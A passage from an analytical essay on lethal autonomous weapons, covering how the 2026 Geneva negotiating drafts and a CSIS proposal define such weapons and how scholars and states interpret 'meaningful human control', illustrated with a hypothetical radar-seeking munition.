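The main objection to defining weapons by task is that weapons have long performed these tasks, so the definition also covers familiar equipment and may lose the support of the states that own it.

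Mines are the least settled case. Sari reports that many in the expert group regard them as outside the category, and that another protocol to the same convention already regulates them. On Sari's account, a mine typically does not choose between alternatives and only reacts to whatever sets it off. This is convincing for a simple pressure mine, but less so for a sea mine that is triggered by the sound of a warship and not by fishing boats. Even the pressure mine's threshold would be a target profile in Article 36's broad sense.

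The exemption for chosen targets would probably cover the German Wren torpedo, because the submarine's crew had picked the ship. If the crew had instead fired it towards a convoy to sink whichever ship it found, the torpedo would have made the final selection. The exemption would not cover Phalanx in automatic mode.

Supporters of a broad definition reply that including a weapon in the definition does not prohibit it. Pakistan told the group that paragraph 25 "does not by itself prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation", and Chile and France made similar points. Separate rules can then treat different weapons differently. The December text would have banned the use of systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, it recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It also recommended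 that states ensure a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. France uses much the same ability to define lethal autonomous weapons, while the Geneva draft would have states prevent it in a wider class of weapons.

Under such rules a navy could keep Phalanx. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) could even permit the radar munitions. It would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, and it lists military radars among these.

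The reply is sound as a matter of drafting, and it avoids using a definition to decide which weapons deserve rules. But governments would have to accept the category before they know what rules will follow. Türkiye, for example, stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Sub-paragraph C of the December draft offered such states some reassurance by leaving open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

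### Software that selects while a person fires

The same radar-matching software could instead run at a headquarters, where it compares 200 signals with the profile, ranks the matches and shows an officer the best one. The officer then presses a button to send a missile to the coordinates. The software does the same matching as before, but it is now a decision-support system, and the arrangement falls outside the Geneva characterization because a person intervenes before the strike.

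The August 2024 draft might have included a system that identifies and selects targets but leaves the firing to a person, since it covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". The November draft dropped those words. Joining the tasks with "and" also excludes such a system, because it does not perform all three. Senator Schiff's bill joins them with "or", so it could cover the system.

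Sari defends the boundary by arguing that decision-support software only informs a decision to use force, whereas an autonomous weapon engages the target itself. This distinction is clear enough when an analyst compares several recommendations and looks for more evidence. It is less clear for the officer with the button, because Sari describes selection as a choice between alternatives, and this officer sees one target and chooses only whether to strike it. The software has already eliminated the other 199 signals. The arrangement still doesn't count as an autonomous weapon because the officer presses the button, however little the officer knows about the target.

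If an engineer removes the button so that the top match goes straight to the missile, the computer and the missile together become a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if the targeting software stays the same. If the engineer instead adds an automatic mode but leaves it switched off, the system is *capable* of all three tasks, and it stays outside the category only if the officers really determine each specific target.

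### The CSIS proposal to count command software

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. *Defining Autonomy* would redefine an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no more human input. The agent could be part of a munition or "the software that commands one and directs the force". Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to adopt this definition in the revised directive.

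They argue that the directive already defines autonomy by function, but that people apply the definition to the drone or munition that delivers the force. In future, the more important choices may come from software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and coordinates thousands of drones. If a central program picks the targets and tells simple drones where to crash, an official who examines one drone at a time will find nothing that selects a target, and the senior review could miss the most important part of the system.

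The proposal would clearly cover a command program that assigned targets and launched drones against them on its own, but it is less certain to cover the software armies use today. Ukraine's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps users tell friend from foe. The American Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, supports intelligence and targeting. As long as people choose the targets and order the strikes, neither system meets the proposed definition.

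Bondar and Mande also describe its scope much more broadly, as any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover Maven and Delta, and arguably a program that plans drones' routes or ranks intelligence reports, even if a person approved every strike. The Pentagon would have to choose between this version and the narrow one, which closes a gap. The broad version could send so much ordinary software to the three senior officials that they would have little time for the dangerous cases. Calling software a weapon could also affect whether lawyers must review it.

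Bondar and Mande want the United States to build command software for drones faster, and to start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises so that officials learn where it fails.

The Geneva characterization can cover the central program without calling it a weapon, because the program and its drones form a "functionally integrated combination". It also usefully excludes software unconnected to any weapon. But command software may direct one set of drones in the morning and another in the afternoon, and officials would then have to decide whether each new combination is a new weapon. Under the CSIS definition, they could examine the program once, though they would still have to test how it behaves with each kind of drone.

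## What meaningful human control requires

Calling a weapon autonomous does not establish whether people have enough control over it. The six radar munitions would fall within the Geneva characterization whether they searched an empty desert or a crowded port. Campaigners and many governments therefore want a separate requirement that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of this requirement have not settled what it demands.

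### The origin of the phrase

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a critique of British policy. A minister had told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said that letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system assessed the legal rules properly. Article 36 thought this cast doubt on the minister's promise, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

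The group set three conditions. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for attacking any specific object. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A human-set objective does not meet these conditions. Article 36 expected that someone would always set some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control."

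In the radar example, the commander starts the attack by releasing the munitions and can be held accountable for doing so. The requirement for information is harder to meet, because no specific target has been identified at launch. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but thought control ceased to be meaningful once a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration. Radars scattered over 100 square kilometres, each with different surroundings, seem to need such separate consideration.

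The phrase "meaningful human control" became influential in 2014, when Article 36 used it in a briefing for the Geneva talks. People soon dropped its reference to individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that this left unclear whether the object of control was the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Some campaigners also built the phrase into their definitions. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without such control. Under that definition, no fully autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control.

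The phrase "meaningful human control" remains in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the Geneva review conference, urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### How much a commander must know

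The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed the strictest early standard in 2014. It required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack rapidly. The radar munitions meet none of these requirements, but neither do most weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that a thrown rock can't be called back either, and that people have attacked without perfect awareness since at least the catapult.

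Horowitz and Scharre started from current practice instead. They imagined a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and so fires a weapon. That person has acted, but without any idea of what the weapon will do. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies wholly on machines for information, yet combines it with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

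1. operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
2. they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
3. the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

On this account, even a weapon that nobody can recall may be under human control. A commander who knows that the area is desert, with no civilians and no transmitters except the enemy's, could release the radar munitions and satisfy all three conditions with just the objective, the target profile and the time limit.

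The same objective is not enough in the earlier case with 4 radars and 200 other transmitters, where about a third of the matches would be wrong. A commander who knows that figure can at least decide whether the attack is lawful. The commander could not decide this from the classifier's 95% recognition rate for radars alone, because the number of wrong strikes depends mostly on the other transmitters.

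This account fits military practice better than the 2014 standard, but it leaves the disputed question to the law. How much information a commander needs to "ensure" lawfulness depends on whether the commander must judge each strike or only the operation as a whole.

### Control before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, extended the idea beyond the moment of launch. Before a conflict, engineers should make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and armed forces should train the people who will use it. During an attack, a commander needs accurate information, a person must act while that information is still relevant, and there must be some potential for timely intervention. Afterwards, there must be a way to hold people accountable, which gives them a reason to be careful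 beforehand.

They point out that a predictable machine can have unpredictable results. The radar munitions always dive at a matching signal, but what they hit depends on which radars are transmitting. Like the ICRC, they think a wider area or a longer search makes the outcome harder to foresee.

Roff and Moyes also require human control at the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, because that is the lowest level at which someone must make legal judgements. A general's order to suppress the enemy's air defences would therefore not be enough. A weapon also could not move from one attack to the next unless a person judged the new attack and ordered the weapon to proceed.

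Lawyers dispute what counts as a single attack. If the whole 40-minute search is one attack, one judgement at launch might cover it. If every dive is an attack, the commander needs up to six judgements and has no opportunity to make them. Roff and Moyes feared that armed forces would stretch "attack" to cover ever larger operations, and wanted the control requirement to prevent this. But they also measure control attack by attack, so the requirement alone cannot determine how large an attack may be. Predictability is the more useful limit in their account, because it makes an attack too large once the commander can no longer foresee what it will do.

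Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, turned this into measures that a commander can take. The report came from the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose each strike, the report recommends a combination of controls:

| Kind of control | In the radar example | What the commander could add |
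|---|---|---|
| On the weapon's use | Radar signals only, 100 square kilometres, 40 minutes | A smaller area, a shorter search, automatic deactivation |
| On the environment | None | An area without civilians, or measures to keep them out during the attack |
| Through human-machine interaction | None after launch | A link for supervising and recalling the munitions |

Under the report's legal test, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. Suppose intelligence places all four radars in one quarter of the area, while the 200 other transmitters are spread evenly across all of it. If the munitions search only that quarter, they will encounter 50 of the other transmitters. They will still match 3.8 radars on average, but only 0.5 other transmitters instead of 2, so the share of wrong matches will fall from about a third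 to about 12%. The mission, profile and classifier have not changed. The improvement comes from the commander's knowledge of where the radars are, which a human-set objective does not include.

### Tracking and tracing

These accounts list things that help people control a weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what control is and proposed two necessary conditions for it. They drew on work about free will, which has long had to explain why a person acting under the influence of a drug or a phobia may not be responsible for the consequences.

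Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. This is a counterfactual test of what the system would do if things were different. They illustrate it with software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, so it was tracking the background instead of the animal.

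The radar munitions fail this test because they would attack a radar next to a full clinic and keep searching after the last friendly aircraft had crossed. In both cases, they would pursue the human-set objective exactly, but their behavior would not reflect the commander's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to achieve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more sophisticated. For example, a city can give self-driving cars their own lane so that they don't have to deal with cyclists. Similarly, the munitions would not need to recognise clinics if they searched only areas without them.

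Tracing requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly blame that person for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition. The radar example has the same flaw if only the developers know the error rates and only the commander knows the area.

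Armed forces can fix this more easily than they can fix tracking, by telling the commander the error rates and training them in what the rates mean. A treaty could require both. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, written before the March 2025 session in Geneva, criticised the negotiating draft for lacking a clear requirement that users understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use.

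Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept an awkward consequence of the tracking condition. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can be in control of it, because the weapon responds to that commander's bad reasons. The munition that strikes beside the clinic would then be under the commander's control if the commander did not care about the patients, but not if the commander did. This is defensible if the concept is meant to identify who is responsible. But meaningful human control then does not guarantee a lawful attack, so it cannot replace the rules on distinction and proportionality.

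### Control shared across an organisation

In most modern attacks, several people share control. Horowitz and Scharre describe air strikes in which lawyers, staff officers and commanders approve a target in advance, and the pilot only delivers the bomb. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar of military targeting, argues that debates about control focus too much on the last person to touch the weapon, when armed forces spread control across many people and stages of planning.

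Another scholar, Roorda, concluded from this in 2016 that autonomous weapons can remain under sufficient control if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. The procedure should confine the weapon to circumstances in which it will do what commanders intend, and those who use it elsewhere are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require someone to be nearby at the moment of attack, but they doubt that existing procedures will be enough. Alongside other duties, a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the staff's ability to deactivate it and its resistance to enemy tampering. The commander may not understand all this, even with an official duty to do so.

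For the radar munitions, a shared process could supply the information the commander lacks. Analysts could map the other transmitters, engineers could estimate how many matches would be wrong, and a lawyer could ask what is near the likely radar sites. This amounts to control only if someone considers the answers together before launch and can refuse to proceed. If each office approves only its own part, nobody judges the attack as a whole.

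In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their model is mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which a commander tells subordinates the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts them to work out the rest.

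Mission command works because subordinates understand the commander's aim and depart from the plan when it no longer makes sense. A lieutenant sent to destroy radars can hold fire at the clinic, or go home once the aircraft have crossed, but the radar munitions can do neither. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. A planning agent might come closer than the munitions, but the commander would need good evidence of its judgement before giving it as much freedom as a lieutenant. Without that evidence, a requirement for "command" would amount to little more than a human-set objective and an accountable officer.

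### Advance control directives

*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) makes the best case for control by prior instruction. It proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would draw one up for a period when nobody can intervene, because events move too fast or so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention.

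The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers. In simulation, they would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow ones so that people could work through the decisions at a human pace. The directive would describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. In the field, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the action authorised for the matching scenario.

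This is much more than a human-set objective. For the radar munitions, a directive could forbid strikes near a list of known clinics, end the search when the aircraft signal that they have crossed, and deactivate the munitions if they find far more matches than intelligence predicted. Later control is also not necessarily better, because a commander who spends two days on the problem with a lawyer may well judge it better than an operator who has ten seconds to approve a strike.

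Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, not that having one would make any particular weapon acceptable. Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Ample evidence shows that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt responds that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will not revise what they agreed.

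But that reliability is a weakness when the situation changes. Suppose medics set up a first-aid tent beside one of the radars 20 minutes after launch. The directive may forbid strikes within 300 metres of any medical post, but the munitions carry only the list of clinics known at launch, and their receivers cannot detect a tent. The munition still strikes, even though the planners foresaw the problem and wrote the right rule. Better sensors would help with the tent, but not with a change that nobody foresaw or one that requires someone to weigh the danger to the patients against the danger to the aircraft.

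The medical comparison also fails here. A patient's directive usually guides a relative or doctor, who can see the patient and interpret the document in light of what has happened, but nobody can do this for a munition without a link after launch.

The longer munitions search, the more likely it is that circumstances will change enough to make a strike unlawful. Suppose such changes occur at random in the search area, on average once every ten hours. The chance of at least one is about 6% during a 40-minute search and about 63% during a ten-hour search. A directive can therefore provide real control over a short attack in a place where little changes, and it may be the only kind of control available for defences that fire within seconds. For a long search among civilians, a directive also needs a communications link, or a rule that the munitions deactivate unless someone renews their permission.

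### The argument for requiring control

Existing treaties on the law of armed conflict do not mention meaningful human control. Its supporters argue that the law implies it, or needs it in order to work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of armed conflict addresses people, who must make the judgements it calls for.
2. Those judgements depend on the circumstances of each attack.
3. People can make them only if they can foresee the weapon's effects and limit them.
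4. Therefore people must keep enough control over each attack to foresee and limit its effects.

Roff and Moyes support the opening premise with the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The objection is that the law is concerned with results, so if software reliably kept civilian harm within lawful limits, it might not matter who had done the assessment, as the British doctrine note of 2011 suggested. Article 36 replied that proportionality has no fixed tipping point that software could find, and depends on a moral judgement by someone who is free to choose otherwise. This reply is persuasive for proportionality, but less so for a technical matter such as recognising a radar's signal. Even if the premise holds, it establishes who must judge but not when, so a commander who judges everything before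 launch could satisfy it.

The second premise makes it harder to judge an attack in advance, because whether attacking a radar is lawful can depend on its surroundings. But circumstances vary less in some places than in others. For example, a ship's crew far from any air route can safely decide in advance to shoot down whatever approaches at a missile's speed. The premise therefore supports strict limits in towns and looser ones at sea, rather than the same degree of control for every attack.

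The third premise requires reasonable foresight, which a commander can lack in the radar attack but have with a less accurate weapon. Horowitz and Scharre can object by pointing to the catapult again, since armies have never foreseen all the effects of their weapons. But a catapult crew chooses an aiming point and its misses land around that point, while a searching munition's mistakes can fall anywhere in 100 square kilometres where something emits the wrong signal. The commander can estimate how many mistakes there will be without knowing who is near them.

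Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who treat meaningful human control as a way to comply with existing law from those who consider it an additional rule, which could make a weapon illegal even if its use complied with all the others. The first view seems to add nothing to existing law, and the argument for meaningful human control does not support the second, because its premises concern only what existing law demands. Roff and Moyes have the best reply, which is that words like "attack" can be interpreted broadly. A state could comply on paper by treating a week of strikes across a province as one attack that one person had judged. An explicit requirement would prevent states from weakening their existing duties in this way.

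So the argument justifies requiring commanders to know the context, understand the weapon and limit where and how long it operates. The stronger requirement that a person approve every strike needs a different justification.

### Human dignity

One possible reason to require human control is dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) hold that human control must prevent breaches of the law when the machine fails, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The third requirement, which concerns dignity, applies however well the machine performs. On this view, a machine that decides to kill people wrongs them because it cannot grasp what it means to kill someone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. The philosopher Peter Asaro bases a similar view on the rights to dignity in the Geneva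 Conventions.

Horowitz, in a 2016 essay on the ethics of these weapons, leaves open whether delegating such decisions inherently undermines dignity. One reason for doubt is that people have long been killed in war without anyone considering them individually. A gunner shelling a position beyond the horizon does not know who is there, and the family of a soldier killed this way may see little dignity in the death. People at risk might also prefer the weapon that is less likely to hit them by mistake. And if the ICRC is right that a human always decides to launch the attack, the machine has not made the kind of decision the dignity argument requires.

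A defender can answer that the gunner at least judged that there were soldiers at that place, whereas an autonomous weapon with a target profile for people would treat anyone who matched it as a target. This difference seems real, and it supports the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The answer is much weaker for the radar example, because destroying an unattended radar violates nobody's dignity, and any crew would be in roughly the same position as soldiers under shellfire. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement also covers property, so it goes further than dignity can justify.

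### The value and danger of a vague standard

Because there are so many accounts of meaningful human control, one state could insist that a person approve every strike, another could accept an operator with a veto, and a third could treat the original programming as enough control. Crootof (2016) gives these examples in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* but regards the vagueness as partly a strength. States often agree on a principle before they agree on its content, as they did with the right to life. The existing legal ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature is vague but still useful. It clearly excludes some weapons and leaves governments to argue about others, such as landmines that deactivate themselves. A vague standard can also adapt to technology that its drafters did not foresee.

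Crootof worries that states might treat control as an end in itself. Suppose a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or with a bomber whose crew has more control but is less accurate. A rule that required the most control would favour the bomber, at greater risk to the crew and to civilians. Crootof therefore proposes, as a floor, that nobody may interpret meaningful human control in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. This floor would still permit empty readings of the phrase, since a government could count programming as control without breaching it, provided its attacks were otherwise lawful. Crootof also denies that a standard of meaningful human control would ensure that somebody is held responsible for every unlawful strike.

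*Human-controllable AI* (2025) tries to make the concept more exact by defining its two parts separately. It defines control as the various methods by which people direct a system, and calls control meaningful only if it is effective enough to anchor responsibility in a person. This explains why the person with the light bulb lacks meaningful control. But the definition helps little in a disputed case, because investigators would have to know whether the commander was responsible before they could tell whether the control was meaningful, and they usually want to establish control first in order to determine responsibility.

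*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) measures human control with a weighted score. Its illustrative weights are 0.25 each for understanding the system and predicting its actions, 0.30 for being able to override it, and 0.10 each for having time to intervene and being able to audit its decisions afterwards. The paper found no published research to support particular weights.

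Scoring forces people to state what they value, but a weighted sum also lets a high score on one factor make up for a zero on another. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, the radar munitions could score at most 0.60 without a recall link, even if the commander understood them perfectly and had studied every building in the area. With a link, they could score 0.75 even if the commander did not understand at all how they worked.

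## Judgement, involvement or control: what states accept

Instead of "meaningful human control", the United States has adopted the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Britain that of "context-appropriate human involvement". The Geneva drafts of 2025 used a third, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Belgium told the expert group in September 2026 that even this wording was a compromise for the many delegations, including its own, that had wanted meaningful human control. UNODA (2026) lists a side event from the same week whose title mentioned "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

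### Three standards and the radar munitions

The American standard, set by Directive 3000.09, concerns what a person decides. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. In the radar example, someone must decide whether releasing six munitions over the area for 40 minutes is justified, given what else is transmitting there. The standard does not require a recall link, nor does it limit how many wrong matches the commander may accept.

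"Involvement" is the loosest of the three terms, since an engineer who tests a weapon is in some sense involved in its use. British policy from 2022 accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. The radar munitions could therefore meet this standard through their target profile, search area and time limit. But Britain asked for more in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, its delegate argued that people must make the legal judgements about expected harm and military advantage, and that "measures of control" then put those judgements into effect. On this view, the 40-minute limit counts as a measure of control only if somebody chose it after considering what might happen in the area.

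The Geneva wording requires both judgement and control, but delegations disagreed about the kind of control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 consultation in which the chair asked whether people must always control or oversee a weapon directly while it selects and engages targets, or can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Many delegations now accept that they can. Under that view, the commander could meet the standard by judging the attack lawful and confining the munitions to an area and time in which that judgement is likely to remain correct. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some observers wanted people always to retain judgement and control over the critical functions themselves. The munitions would not meet that requirement because they select and strike targets on their own.

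The standards give different results when a commander has judgement without much control, or control without judgement:

| Standard | Careful study before launch, no recall link | Recall link, no study of the area |
|---|---|---|
| United States: judgment | Probably met | Not met |
| Britain: involvement | Probably met | Arguably met |
| Geneva: judgement and control | Met if limits on area and time count as control | Not met |

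### The American argument against "control"

In March 2026 the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The argument is that the law of armed conflict does not mention controlling a machine, and that people can meet many of its requirements before launch. On this reasoning, control is one way to obey the law, not a separate legal requirement. Israel and Australia took the same position in September.

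An officer can also control strikes without exercising judgement, for example by approving every recommendation by reflex. This would fail a standard based on judgement but might meet one based only on control.

The ICRC accepts part of the argument, telling the group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. However, it holds that existing rules require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in a specific attack. The remaining dispute is whether people must be *able* to act on their judgement or need only judge conscientiously.

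Pakistan's delegate drew the same distinction, calling care "a standard of conduct" and capacity "an ability to act". If care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the obligation whatever the weapon could do. For example, a commander who had studied the area honestly might meet it even if the radar munitions could search for ten hours and nobody could recall them.

Critics also object to the standard's flexibility. If the right level of judgement depends on the context, and each state assesses the context for itself, others have no benchmark for checking its conduct. Sri Lanka warned that armed forces could easily cite the operational context to lower the threshold. Flexibility alone does not make a rule useless. The proportionality rule has no fixed threshold either, but unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment", it specifies what a commander must weigh.

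Varella quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But the United States argues that the law contains no separate requirement of control, and the Pentagon's directive uses the word "judgment". On that reading, the restriction might rarely apply.

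In September the US delegation named three measures that it considers necessary in every attack with an autonomous weapon: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and taking steps to limit civilian harm. How much people must do depends on what is feasible, for example on how much time they have. Naming these measures partly answers the objection, because an investigator could ask whether anyone had estimated the civilian harm from the radar strikes and what they had done to reduce it.

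### Why the order of the words mattered

During the final week of talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the older phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" before it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Finland's delegate came close to saying that a machine could do this, remarking that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after people no longer could. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

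States disagreed more about the next sentence. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway and Pakistan feared that this would make a decision before launch sufficient. Ireland wanted people also to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defences with only seconds to respond, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return.

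Norway supported Ireland's idea but interpreted it more narrowly, to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. Norway gave the example of the duty of constant care, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

This seems the best reading. In the earlier case of the first-aid tent, the commander must reconsider the attack and needs a way to act on the new decision. The radar munitions therefore need either a recall link or a search so short that such changes are unlikely. A ship's gun that has only a few seconds to stop a missile needs neither, because there is no time for a second judgement.

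The chair's order prevailed. At a preparatory meeting the following week, he told delegates that the adopted report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Türkiye read these words more narrowly. In its statement on the evening of adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript, it said they set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

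### The measures for exercising control

Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft listed four measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair's revision of 3 September split one of them in two to make the chain of command a separate measure. He described most of his other changes to the list as stylistic, though delegations continued to negotiate the paragraphs on control that night.

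People must use the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. China thought "responsible" was subjective but was prepared to accept the word. The radar attack easily meets this requirement if the commander who releases the munitions answers to a superior.

**Human assessment.** A person must assess the legal obligations that apply, and the July draft added ethical considerations. Israel wanted to keep only the chain of command. The United Arab Emirates wanted a clear distinction between the two so that ethical considerations would not create new legal duties. The United States proposed an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage. It would be harder for a commander to meet that requirement by just signing a form. In the earlier example with 200 other transmitters, the commander would have to consider the two wrong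 matches expected on average, as well as the people near the real radars.

**Limits on effects.** The people responsible must be able to limit the weapon's effects by restricting the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. The radar munitions meet this requirement because they search only for radar signals, within 100 square kilometres and for 40 minutes. A search of 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours might also meet it, because the requirement sets no maximum. The United States thought it was not enough that people "can" limit the effects, and wanted the text to require measures that actually limit civilian harm. China wanted to keep only the restriction on types of target, arguing that different battles call for different measures.

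The July draft had also mentioned the number of engagements, but the chair removed those words because he considered the number part of the scale of operation. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the words restored. Norway argued that limiting how many engagements a weapon can carry out before people must authorise it again is a practical way to keep its actions in line with their intent. Such a limit would make no difference to the six munitions, which can strike at most six times. It could matter much more for reusable drones that return to base to rearm.

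Under one measure, a weapon must not materially change its mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises the change. Belgium noted that "a human" could be anyone, even an employee of the manufacturer, and suggested "a human operating the system" instead. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. The United States also objected, on practical and legal grounds.

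Türkiye accepted the measure as sub-paragraph (d) of paragraph 36 on the last evening, but recorded its understanding that a weapon may still perform autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. This reading is reasonable, because a drone could hardly fly if it needed permission to avoid an obstacle. However, self-protection is more harmful if it includes shooting at whoever threatens the drone.

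Under this reading, whether a weapon has changed its mission depends on how specific the parameters are. Suppose the planning agent described earlier directs the radar munitions and decides to attack a power station. If the commander authorised only strikes on signals that match the target profile, the agent has changed its mission and needs permission. If the commander authorised "whatever is necessary for friendly aircraft to cross safely", the agent could treat the power station as part of its existing mission. A broad human-set objective would then weaken the measure meant to stop a weapon from expanding its task.

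People must be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner. The radar munitions without a recall link seem to fail this requirement, unless a timer that disables them after 40 minutes is enough. The United States objected that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. Its own proposal, based on the convention's protocol on mines, called for measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. China wanted developers to include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", and pointed out that some small weapons already deactivate automatically when they lose their connection.

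The United States suggested a further measure for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement where feasible, in response to Ireland's worry about long delays between a person's judgement and the strike. The US delegate also cited India's observation that there could be various ways to abort an attack.

Feasibility is a sensible limit when a missile is two seconds from impact, but it could also excuse a poor design. If the friendly aircraft finish crossing after ten minutes, the radar munitions have served their purpose, but a commander without a link to them has no feasible way to stop them. The American wording would be much stronger if it also required states to consider, when they design or buy the weapon, whether including a link is feasible.

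States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to introduce the list with the words "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's introductory wording for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory but was willing to keep the chair's wording for now. Such wording makes agreement easier, but it lets governments differ on whether a measure such as a recall link is required.

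### What the text leaves out

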